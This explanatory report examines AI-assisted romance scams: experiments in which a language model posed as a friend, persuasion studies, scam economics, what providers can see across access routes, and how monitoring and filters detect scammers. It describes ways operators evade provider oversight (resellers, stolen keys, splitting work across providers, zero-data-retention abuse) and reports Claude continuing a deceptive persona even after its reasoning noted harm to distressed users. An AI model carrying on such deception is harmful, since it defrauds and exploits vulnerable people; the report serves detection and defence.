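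Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was a machine, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. The model forgot one participant's name and at another point introduced itself twice, and people accepted forgetfulness as an excuse. Greenberg reports that only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was a model. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a model, however, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing.

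Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which also makes the warning signs of a scam seem obvious to victims afterwards. The question may instead have become much easier, because choosing the more machine-like of two partners takes less insight than suspecting a machine in the first place. A target like Martin has no second partner to compare with Elena, and nobody tells him that one of his friends is artificial. Still, the result suggests that the messages differed recognisably, so a general warning might help people who receive it in time.

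### How far the experiment can be trusted

WIRED's headline claims more than this comparison can support, because the result depends heavily on who the humans were. Greenberg writes that the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams. But the final paper, published by the computing association USENIX, describes several human partners recruited from the university, who received six hours of training over two days and did the study as part of their regular work. The paper says that they lacked a real scammer's months of experience and the desperation of forced labour, and that their performance probably understates what a real operation can do.

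The error could go in either direction, though. A compound worker has more practice than a university employee but may be messaging dozens of targets after 16 hours at a desk. The worker's messages could therefore be shorter and less attentive than those of someone with only a few participants. An experiment with experienced scammers would settle the question, but ethics boards are unlikely to approve one.

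The two requests weren't the same either. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the model suggested a productivity app, which Greenberg says it presented as a program its persona had written. Some participants might have tried a friend's program as a favour but refused a game from anyone because it wasn't to their taste. The researchers used different apps because two identical requests would have aroused suspicion. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have kept that precaution and shown how much of the gap came from the app.

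The installations are also weaker evidence than the trust scores, because ten against four is a small difference. Every participant received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed an app at the human partner's request also did so at the model's, an exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of 0.03. If three or fewer did, the p-value is above 0.05, and it reaches 0.18 if none did, which is well within the range of chance.

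The ten withdrawals can't explain the result by themselves, since each of those people had both kinds of partner. They could still have biased it if people who found the model tiresome were more likely to leave. Counting all ten as refusals of both requests would reduce the installation rates to about 31% for the model and 13% for the human partners.

The percentages are hard to apply to real scams for other reasons too. The participants had agreed to chat every day and received a modest payment, whereas most people who get a wrong-number text can ignore it. The experiment therefore skipped the Hook, where scammers lose many of their targets. Gressel and colleagues argue that university volunteers are probably more comfortable with technology than typical victims, and so harder to fool. But the volunteers also had less reason to be suspicious, because a university had introduced them to both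 partners. The chats lasted a week, much less than the months that many victims describe. Installing a free app takes only a minute or two, so the 46% figure is not an estimate of how many people would hand over their savings.

The models date from early 2025, and the program around them was a research prototype. Newer models may maintain a persona more consistently over months, but their makers may also have trained them to refuse the role more often. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

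Despite these objections, the study supports a narrower finding, that a language model available in early 2025 could pass as a friend by text for a week with people who weren't looking for a machine, and that many of them grew fond of it. Gressel and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that models "may match humans in building emotional trust". Their evidence that a model would do better than a practised scammer is weak.

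### Larger experiments on persuasion

Other researchers have run much bigger experiments on persuading strangers to change their opinions or what they do with their money. None involved romance, but they help to show when and why a model persuades better than a person.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found the largest difference in real money, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They hired 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. In text chats of about ten minutes, a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 study bonus. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the model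 gave about 21p more.

This comparison avoids several weaknesses of the trust experiment. It included 2,888 people, and the human persuaders were professional canvassers, although they were more used to meeting donors than texting them. The model and the canvassers also asked for the same thing. Participants rated the model as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, much as Gressel and colleagues' volunteers did. However, the stakes were tiny and the charity was real. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had left a detectable effect.

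In other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues investigated why models persuade so well. They compared how much models and people, including elite competitive debaters, changed others' political opinions. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each to write. The models' replies averaged 294 words, arrived within a second, and changed people's opinions more. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Under these limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

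This matters for romance fraud because Elena can't send Martin 294 words within a second. Gressel and colleagues limited their personas to a sentence or two at a time. A romance scammer therefore mostly can't use the large amounts of information that gave models their lead in political arguments, at least until the conversation turns to how the trading works. Even at human speed, though, the models equalled some of the best debaters in the world, and a scam operation would need much less skill than that. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't slow the model down in the donation experiment, so its lead there may have had other causes.

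The rules of these experiments also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage that scam workers don't have. Nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Scam workers routinely paste from scripts and can now paste from ChatGPT too. The gap between a model and a worker who uses one may be much smaller than the gap between a model and an unaided canvasser.

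Participants could also hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether the participant felt lied to (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the investment pitch, a target who asks Elena to explain her uncle's trading method may therefore feel better informed even if her answer is entirely invented.

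*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the fraudster's investment pitch. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers who were paid to steer people also succeeded, but significantly less often. The chatbot's influence did not weaken when the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's product and disclosed the bank's interest. However, choosing the worse of two funds is a smaller step than opening an account with a stranger's help and borrowing money to put in it.

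### When the subject never comes up

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an apparently contrary result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot for everyday use and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version for those eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

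Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points, while the covert argument shifted them by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

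The main reason was a lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy, basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people with the covert chatbot. But lack of opportunity isn't the full explanation, because even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them. The chatbot was also allowed to mention basic income only in passing, at most once in a relevant conversation, and a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument.

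A romance scammer doesn't face the same restriction. Elena can bring up her uncle's trading whenever she likes, and once Martin shows interest she can talk about little else. Velez and colleagues also studied a chatbot that everyone knew was a machine, whereas the scam depends on a false identity. Their weak result is therefore no reason to think a model would fail at the investment pitch.

Experiments that begin with a willing listener may not show how much a language model helps a scammer. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers had agreed to chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid to. Outside a study, the scammer must first get a reply and then keep a stranger interested for weeks. A model that persuades twice as well adds little if only a few more people answer the first message. Using a model to write varied opening messages cheaply in many languages could increase the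 number of victims more than better conversation would, but none of these experiments measured that.

### Trafficked workers are hard to undercut

Whether scam operations replace chat workers with language models also depends on cost. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was cheaper than an API for handling the same conversations. They gave no figures, but an invented example can illustrate the comparison.

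Suppose a compound spends $10 a day on a captive worker's food, bed and guards, and the worker keeps 20 conversations going. Replacing the worker saves money only if software can run each conversation for less than 50 cents a day. If each target gets 50 replies a day, the limit is one cent per reply. For each reply, the operation pays for the model to process the persona, the summaries and the recent messages, as well as to write the sentence that Martin sees. It must also pay for the surrounding program and someone to maintain it.

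Falling model prices make that limit easier to meet. But compounds can also make money from the workers themselves. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that operations get free labour and then "also get money for those people", because they sometimes ransom workers when they have finished with them. If the worker in the example is ransomed for $5,000 after a year, that comes to almost $14 a day, which is more than the upkeep. The compound would then earn less by using a free model than by keeping the captive, provided both brought in the same amount from targets.

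No published figures show that falling prices have made automation cheaper than human labour. In July 2026 Mirsky still gave cheap labour as a likely reason that operations hadn't fully automated, saying that they may not "yet feel forced to automate". The cases that OpenAI and AP published in 2026 also involved human chat workers. Their use is only indirect evidence about costs, since an operation might keep its workers out of habit or because it doesn't trust the software.

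The amount each conversation brings in may matter more than the cost of running it. One Bangladeshi survivor had to promise $200,000 in profit over 18 months, or about $365 a day. He didn't necessarily earn that much, but at that level a 5% change in takings is worth $18 a day, more than the whole upkeep in the example. A model that won slightly more trust would therefore pay for itself even at a high price, but it wouldn't be worth using at any price if it put off a few good targets. An operation would need reliable evidence of which effect a model had, and a one-week study with 22 volunteers doesn't provide it.

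Giving ChatGPT to existing workers is a much easier decision. Many of the forced workers whom Reuters described used the free version, so their bosses could get better English and faster replies for almost nothing. Because most of the known use doesn't depend on API prices, those prices are a poor guide to how much difference language models already make.

Replacing the chat workers with software would create a bottleneck at the stage where the money is taken. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 260 chat workers and 40 other staff. If software replaced the chat workers and produced three times as many trusting targets, the remaining 40 people would have to take money from three times as many targets and launder the proceeds. Since insiders don't want to leave that stage to a machine, the operation would have to train more senior staff or pass over some of the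 targets.

Unlike a scam compound, a small team in a rented flat has no captives to exploit or ransom, and it must pay workers who could leave. It also gains more from staying small, because police can find a walled compound with hundreds of workers more easily than a few people with laptops. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who leads the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, told Greenberg that automation would let scammers work from "somebody's two-bedroom apartment". That is a prediction, but if cheaper models do start to replace chat workers, small teams that pay wages have the strongest reason to switch first.

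## What can a model provider see of a romance scam?

A model provider has only the text that reaches its servers and the details of the account that sent it. A small team that automated its chats with targets would have to send every conversation to a provider, unless it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A worker who occasionally pastes a sentence into ChatGPT sends far less text.

### Inside one exchange

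An exchange is one request to a model and the model's reply. When Martin writes that his knee kept him awake, and the worker playing Elena has a model translate the message, the exchange consists of Martin's sentence in English and the same sentence in Chinese. The worker's sympathetic answer makes another exchange that looks just as harmless. A woman in Shanghai with a boyfriend in Ohio could produce the same two exchanges word for word.

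Requests through an API usually contain more. A model typically has no record of earlier requests, so the software resends the system prompt and part of the conversation history each time. Gressel and colleagues' experimental program resent its persona and daily plan this way. A provider that received a similar request from a real operation could read Elena's whole biography. It could also read the plan to bring up trading in the third month, but only if the operator had included that plan in the prompt. Otherwise, the prompt would just describe a friendly furniture importer who remembers past conversations.

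Some exchanges are suspicious on their own. OpenAI reports that a scammer in Date Bait, the fake Indonesian dating agency, shared with ChatGPT a letter telling a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data-processing error. Few people would have an innocent reason to need help with such a letter. In romance baiting, though, this kind of text tends to appear in the Sinker stage, when the target has already begun to pay.

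### Across many exchanges

A provider learns more when it can connect exchanges. If one account translates messages to 20 men in an evening, and all of them are told about the same uncle who trades cryptocurrency, the provider can see from the account's history that one persona has many targets. It could not see this from any single translation. If 40 accounts paste in the same wrong-number text about a pet's vet appointment, they are probably working from the same playbook, but the provider has to compare accounts to find that out.

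The shift from romance to money is harder to detect because it takes so long. OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and replies in its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm. Martin and Elena chat for three months before he opens his trading account, so by then the provider would normally have deleted the logs from the first two months. If the software sends a summary of the earlier chat with each request, that can fill part of the gap, but a worker who only uses the model to translate sentences sends no summaries. Consumer chat accounts normally keep old conversations unless the user deletes them, which makes their history more useful to an investigator.

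Both providers that have published romance cases consider connecting related interactions essential. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". When OpenAI's systems flag activity, its reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation and the record of relevant behaviour over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts.

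Innocent users produce these patterns too. A companion app has one persona and thousands of users, a sales team shares a script, and a couple who have been together for three months may well start discussing money.

### Outside the provider's systems

The provider sees a draft or translation of a message, but can't tell whether the worker sent it, changed it or gave up on that target. It doesn't see the messaging app where Martin reads what Elena sends, or his transfer, which goes through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. It doesn't see the trading site with its invented balance either, unless somebody used the model to build the site or make an image of it.

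A provider can learn about these events second-hand when scammers write about them, as they did in Date Bait, but the provider cannot check their claims against bank statements.

Other companies have information that the model provider lacks. A messaging company can see which numbers an account contacts and which recipients report it, even if it can't read the encrypted messages. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp. Meta had identified activity on its own platform related to the romance-baiting accounts that OpenAI reported in February 2025.

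### Six ways to reach a model

How much a provider can see also depends on how the scammer accesses the model. In the table below, "payment" means the fee for using the model, because whichever route the scammer uses, the provider cannot see the money a victim sends.

| Route | Text | System prompt | Real user | Payment | Wider pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat account | Yes, whatever the user types or pastes | Usually none from the user; any persona is in the chat itself | Account details, though a VPN can hide the location | Yes, unless the account is free | Within the account, and across accounts the provider can link |
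| Direct API customer | Yes | Yes | The customer, but not necessarily each worker | Yes | Yes, in the traffic it still stores |
| Third-party software | The part the software forwards | Yes, the software maker's | Usually only the software maker | The maker's, not the scammer's | Partly, because one account mixes many users |
| Reseller | Yes | Yes, if the reseller forwards it | No | The reseller's, sometimes with a stolen card | Poorly, because accounts mix customers and customers change accounts |
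| Zero-data-retention customer | While processing it, but not afterwards | While processing it, but not afterwards | The customer | Yes | Very little under older arrangements; more under new ones |
| Open-weight model run privately | No | No | No | No | No |

Consumer accounts give the provider a fairly complete view of what one worker does with the model. The provider learns less about who the worker is, since scam workers often use a VPN and the free version of ChatGPT doesn't need a payment card.

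A provider sees a direct API customer's instructions as well as its conversations, and can examine all of that customer's traffic together. But it may be unable to tell one worker from another. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers use safety identifiers, which are strings that each stand for one end user. They let the customer trace abuse back to a person and let OpenAI block that person instead of the whole customer.

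Safety identifiers matter most when a scammer reaches the model through other software. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a gateway, a service that passes requests from apps to several providers, can forward a user's identifier without revealing who the user is. An honest translation company has a good reason to send identifiers, since it is then less likely to lose its whole account because of one scammer. A company that sells to scam operations doesn't have to send them, and the provider can't easily check whether any it does send are accurate.

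Third-party software can also limit what a model provider sees. According to C4ADS, the Dify service connected to SCRM Champion can filter data before it reaches a model. KT's customers could pay it in cryptocurrency, so a model provider would have no record of those payments and would know only the account that KT used. KT stores the chat logs, so it is much better placed than OpenAI to recognise Elena and her 20 admirers.

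The company that made a model may not handle the text that passes through it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through the version that Google manages on its own cloud, the cloud company processes the data. Anyone who wants to know what a scammer asked Claude through one of these services has to start with Amazon or Google.

Among the arrangements in which a provider still receives the text, resellers hide the most about who sent it. In an investigation of virus research, Anthropic found a single account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A romance scammer's messages on such an account would be mixed with other customers' work, such as a grant application. Anthropic didn't have the customers' names, but it could see that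 the account's email address was random and that its operators logged in through connections they shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

Resellers also create accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards, or use access keys stolen from real companies. When a reseller uses a stolen key, the provider sees a real customer's account and payment history. The reseller may keep and sell the conversations, so a scammer who hides from the provider this way can leave a copy with a less scrupulous company.

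### When the provider keeps no text

A provider's systems can still check text from customers with zero data retention as it passes through. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for these customers, so it may have a record that a conversation was flagged but not the text that triggered the flag. Account and billing details also remain. But the provider can't go back to a conversation or compare it with an earlier one.

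OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately. In Elena's case, they would separately assess a remark about a knee, one about breakfast, and a good-luck wish for an exam. OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, lets software look for patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in another version, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

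Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also store conversations in the customer's cloud while automated systems examine a rolling window of them. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them. That suits a bank that wants to know about a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but if the customer were the scam operation, the alerts would go to the scammers.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published soon after OpenAI's announcement, points out that "our employees can't see it" is different from "our systems can't see it", because software has to read the text to scan it. It adds that both companies designed these systems mainly to counter cyberattacks. Anthropic says its software looks for things such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Neither announcement explains whether the new monitoring would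 look for one persona courting many people.

Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, unless a customer has the new safeguards or special permission. This is of limited help against romance fraud, because less capable models can also write romantic messages. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the stricter rule doesn't cover.

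A scam compound is unlikely to get zero data retention in its own name, because Anthropic and OpenAI approve customers for it individually. A scammer could more easily use the product of a legitimate business that has it, or an API key stolen from one. Anthropic says state-linked researchers abused zero data retention to evade its controls, but neither its dating-app case nor OpenAI's Date Bait report mentions such abuse.

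If a scammer rents an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it privately, the host can see the text, much as any other API provider can. Some of the companies on CloudSeven's list of connections, such as Fireworks, offer this hosting. Providers occasionally learn by accident that someone is running a model privately. OpenAI discovered that a Chinese influence operation, unrelated to romance fraud, was using locally run models because one of its members had asked ChatGPT to edit the operation's status reports.

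### GTG-15001: 4,700 personas and an ordinary-looking prompt

A provider can reconstruct much of a scam operation even when the operators reach its model largely through resellers, as Anthropic did with a network of fake dating apps it reported in September 2026. Anthropic calls the group behind the apps GTG-15001 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). The group was an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026) also reports that the apps targeted users in the United States.

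During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages. That is about 94 messages per person and 500 per persona. Because the counts of people and personas are minimums, the true averages may be lower. Individual use presumably varied widely, with some people leaving after a few lines and others writing every evening.

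Five hundred messages over 14 days is about 36 a day, which an enthusiastic human dater could easily type, so a reviewer who looked at one persona would have seen a plausible human pace. The whole network was producing about two messages a second, day and night, but a reviewer would have had to connect the accounts to see that.

Roughly three quarters of the profiles users swiped through were AI personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell them apart. The studio recruited the real people by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and follow on social media. They were there mainly to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls. A user who had just had a video call with one match had less reason to suspect the next three. If the studio had one real person for every three AI personas, as in the feed, it would have needed about 1,600 people, but Anthropic gives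 no number.

The paid workers wrote little themselves. For each message, a small model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. If Claude was about to answer the same user, the worker's choice took precedence. The small model also rated the attractiveness of faces and checked photos and voice recordings, while a separate image model produced profile pictures.

No provider could see the full service from its own share of the work. One company received requests for short replies and ratings of faces, another received portraits to edit, and Anthropic received conversations. Anthropic describes the use of several providers as deliberate misuse, but dividing the work this way doesn't prove an intention to hide, because an honest app would also use a cheap model for quick suggestions and an image model for images. The companies had to exchange information to see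 the full service, and Anthropic gave the others the details that concerned them.

Claude's system prompt looked like one for an ordinary companion or role-play app. Its instructions were never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead the conversation through a fixed series of stages. A companion app whose customers know they are talking to software may also have the model stay in character, and it can't offer a video call either. The instructions look damning to anyone who knows what the apps advertised, but that advertising, which gave users their beliefs about the personas, was outside the conversation.

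The charges were outside the conversation too. Messages and matches used up an allowance, and users bought refills with coins inside the app. Elena has to mention trading at some point if she wants Martin's savings, but a GTG-15001 persona only had to keep the user writing and never had to mention money. This explains why Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charges were visible within any exchange, although the instruction never to admit to being automated was at least a reason to look further.

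In nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude replied in character. In a small number of them, its reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, identified the harm. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or were in acute distress. Claude still didn't refuse and sent the user another message as the persona. In these cases the provider had a warning within a single exchange, written by its own model, but Anthropic doesn't report how many such cases there were or whether any monitoring system detected them at the time.

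GTG-15001 was a paid dating service that deceived users about the companionship they were buying, not a classic investment scam. Anthropic describes no fake trading platform, no plea for help with a hospital bill and no senior worker who took over to collect the victim's savings. The service was more automated than Date Bait in one respect, because its personas could carry on a conversation without handing it to a human "mentor". But users were paying for the chat, so the case doesn't show that Claude could persuade someone like Martin to hand over $50,000.

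The harm to users is mostly unknown. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), notes that Anthropic did not disclose the studio's name, the users' ages and sexes, how much money was lost, or whether any user had gone to the police. The article compares the apps to a scam known on the Chinese internet as *beng laotou*, in which invented women keep men chatting and paying.

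Anthropic's account nevertheless includes many details that can't have been in the conversations. It describes invented likes and visitors, pre-recorded "video", a list of users who had begun to suspect a bot, and features designed to mislead app store reviewers. Some of this came from developer documentation. The studio had used Claude to build the apps, which probably let Anthropic see how they worked behind the chats. A customer who wrote the software elsewhere and sent only the conversations would have revealed less.

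Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the studio. It says that most of the accounts belonged to known reseller networks, and that it often shuts down such accounts through general checks for account abuse. So a provider may ban a romance operation because of how it opened its accounts, even if no one has read its romantic messages.

### Accounts that gave themselves away

The people behind Date Bait were much easier to identify because they used ChatGPT for office work. A few said they were scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Others asked for help analysing the operation's finances, updating the fake dating site and connecting their software to OpenAI's API. They tracked performance across departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team".

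The operation's daily reports cover its targets together, so the provider can see from one exchange that the operation is courting 20 men, without comparing 20 separate chats.

Date Bait's chatbot would have been harder to judge from its own traffic. Its receptionist prompt resembles the one in GTG-15001 and those of many lawful products. OpenAI banned the API customer together with the ChatGPT accounts, but doesn't report which it noticed first. The office work may have led OpenAI to the chatbot, or may only have confirmed a suspicion that began with the chatbot or the advertisements.

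Such paperwork helps only if the provider can connect it to the chats. If a compound used KT for translation and CloudSeven for supervision, its requests would go through two software makers' accounts. Even if both companies used the same model, the provider might have a worker's performance report in one account and the message about Martin's knee in the other, with nothing to link them.

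## How well can usage monitoring pick out scammers?

A provider can't pay people to read every conversation, so it runs cheap automatic checks on all the traffic, then has investigators read a small part of it. The cheapest checks do badly on romance fraud because they judge one message at a time, and a scammer's messages can seem friendly on their own. Checks that use more history or compare accounts do better in tests. But scammers are so rare among a provider's users that even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag innocent people.

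### From a message to an investigator

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier that scores each message or exchange. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to recognise particular violations. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. They have to process trillions of words and word fragments, so each check must use little computing power.

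A newer method checks a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of having a second language model reread the text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on these activations and tested it on hacking. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. It slowed the main model's output by only 0.6%. Checking every message for fraud this way would take less computing, but the classifier can't distinguish a scammer from a girlfriend who sends the same request word for word, because the activations would be identical.

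A score for the whole conversation can take the order of events into account. Elena asks about Martin's savings in the first week, moves him to another app soon afterwards and mentions her uncle's trading months later. Each of these is ordinary on its own, but together they follow the playbook. The provider can calculate such a score only if it still has the earlier messages or a summary of them.

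The provider can also compare accounts to find those that share a persona or a script. Account and payment records add evidence that doesn't depend on the text, such as a card that pays for many accounts, a login connection shared with banned users or a sudden jump in activity. User identifiers like the ones OpenAI recommends can also help with API customers, according to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*. None of these signals proves romance fraud, because a reseller with honest customers can produce most of them.

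Finally, investigators read the flagged conversations and look for evidence elsewhere. Anthropic says its team compares its records with outside reports and watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. This can turn up facts missing from the chats, such as how GTG-15001 advertised its dating apps.

### A filter test with 250 invented courtships

Gressel and colleagues tested how well message-by-message checks recognise romance baiting. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, which developers can add to their own products. Because their ethics rules didn't allow them to send real victims' chats to outside companies, they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each of four types: romance baiting, tax scams, ordinary chats, and e-commerce scams in which the scammer pretends to have overpaid and demands the difference back.

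Each romance-baiting dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and stopped before the Sinker. The researchers took the themes from a scam playbook, including tailored flattery, a tragic past, hints of wealth and dreams of a shared future. GPT-4.1 checked the dialogues for these themes, and three experts on romance baiting reviewed 40% of them. The researchers ran every message through the filters and counted a conversation as flagged if any message triggered a filter.

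| Type of dialogue | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API | Flagged by Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that the filters detected 0% of the romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's tool had flagged 47 of them, Llama Guard five and Perspective four, but the researchers read the flagged dialogues, found that every flag was for the wrong reason, and discounted them all. For example, OpenAI's tool classed as harassment a message in which one person said they were rooting for the other's awkwardness. The paper describes the mistaken flags as a false positive rate of 100%, though that term normally means the share of innocent conversations that a filter flags, not the share of flags that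 are mistaken.

The tools recognised none of the scams, but a provider looking for accounts to examine more closely might still use a mislabelled flag if it fell more often on scams than on innocent chats. OpenAI's tool flagged 47 romance-baiting dialogues (18.8%) and only one ordinary chat. But the romance dialogues were long, at about 280 messages each, so one mistaken flag in roughly every 1,300 messages would be enough to produce that rate. A week of messages between a real couple might set off the filter just as often, and the test included no honest couples for comparison.

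The test has other limits. A language model generated the dialogues, and real scammers may be clumsier or subtler. OpenAI's and Google's tools check mainly for toxic or harmful speech rather than fraud, which explains why they also missed every tax scam. All three are public tools for developers, not the internal systems providers use to monitor accounts, so the test doesn't measure OpenAI's or Google's own detection rate.

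Llama Guard's results are the most informative because it flagged 244 of the 250 tax scams under the same rule. It can detect fraud that contains threats and urgent demands for money, but the Hook and Line stages of a romance scam contain neither.

Anthropic told Greenberg in July 2026 that it had introduced new fraud detection systems since the early-2025 model used in the trust experiment. It did not say how many scammers these systems catch. It said Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams, but that figure measures the model's replies, not whether monitoring would find a scammer's account. The researchers also suspected that the simulations included the investment pitch, which is much easier to recognise than the courtship before it.

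### Reading the whole conversation

Filters can do better when they get a whole conversation instead of single messages. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) compared three versions of Llama Guard with another safety classifier, MD-Judge, on complete scam conversations. MD-Judge did best, and on one dataset it missed only 4.5% of the scams. Because it was tested on complete conversations, the result doesn't show whether it would have flagged a scam before the request for money.

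*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that follows a conversation as it develops. After the first three messages, a language model writes a summary, estimates the threat and compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be. It updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the threat is high. A second step uses the summary, the latest messages and any checks on links or phone numbers to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam.

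The researchers tested it on 83 conversations from real romance frauds. The person who compiled the collection had chatted with scammers posing as army officers, doctors, oil workers and celebrities. Half of the conversations had at least 469 messages. The researchers cut each one off before the fraud succeeded or the scammer confessed, then gave the same language model different amounts of the conversation history.

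| What the detector used | Romance frauds caught |
|---|---|
| Each message separately | About 7% |
| The last six messages | 48.2% |
| The whole conversation at once | 97.6% |
| A running summary | 100% |

This is good evidence that history matters, because the model and the conversations were the same each time. The 100% score doesn't show whether the detector can tell scams from innocent conversations, because the collection contains no innocent ones and a detector that flagged everybody would have scored the same. The detector typically raised the alarm after six messages. This may be excellent early detection, or the detector may tend to flag strangers who say they are army officers, whether or not they are scammers.

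To measure false alarms, Adnan and colleagues assembled a second collection, with 128 scams of eight kinds and 150 innocent conversations. The detector caught 126 of the scams and wrongly flagged four innocent conversations, or 2.7%. According to the paper, all four were among the 15 innocent conversations that the researchers had written to resemble scams. In a separate test with 76 such lookalikes, the detector wrongly flagged five, or 6.6%, including two of the ten harmless wrong-number conversations. The lookalikes also included family emergencies, recruiters and talk about cryptocurrency, but had no category for two people falling in love online, the group for which a provider most needs to know the false positive rate.

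One of the two scams the detector missed was a case of romance baiting that read like a conversation between friends and never reached an investment, a payment or a link. If Elena's operation used a model only for the Line and handed Martin to a senior colleague for the Sinker, the provider would have many conversations like that one.

The detector works on the recipient's side, where it can read every message in the chat. A provider has the same access only if a scam operation runs the whole chat through the provider's API.

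Other researchers have asked models to track how far a scam has progressed. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) used GPT-4o to assign messages to one of seven stages based on a person's message history. The stages run from the search for an ideal partner through grooming and the "sting" to defrauding the victim again. In principle, a provider could use such labels to give priority to conversations that are moving towards a request for money.

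Picking out scammers has proved difficult for language models. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned reports to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, into 11,573 scam conversations. After each turn, a model estimated how close the scam was to its final stage, such as the demand for payment. The main score is roughly the chance that a method rates a turn near the end as riskier than an earlier one, so guessing would score 50%. Four general language models scored between 63% and 70%. A simple formula that used only the turn number scored 77.6%, and BERT, a much older and smaller language model that the researchers trained for the task, scored 83.4%.

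The comparison was somewhat unfair to the general models, because the researchers had fitted the formula and BERT to other conversations from the same collection. The general models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Every conversation was a scam, so the test measured whether a method could tell when the danger was rising, not whether it could tell a scam from a romance. When the alarm was set to allow 10% false positives, every method's first warning came late, about two turns or less before the final stage.

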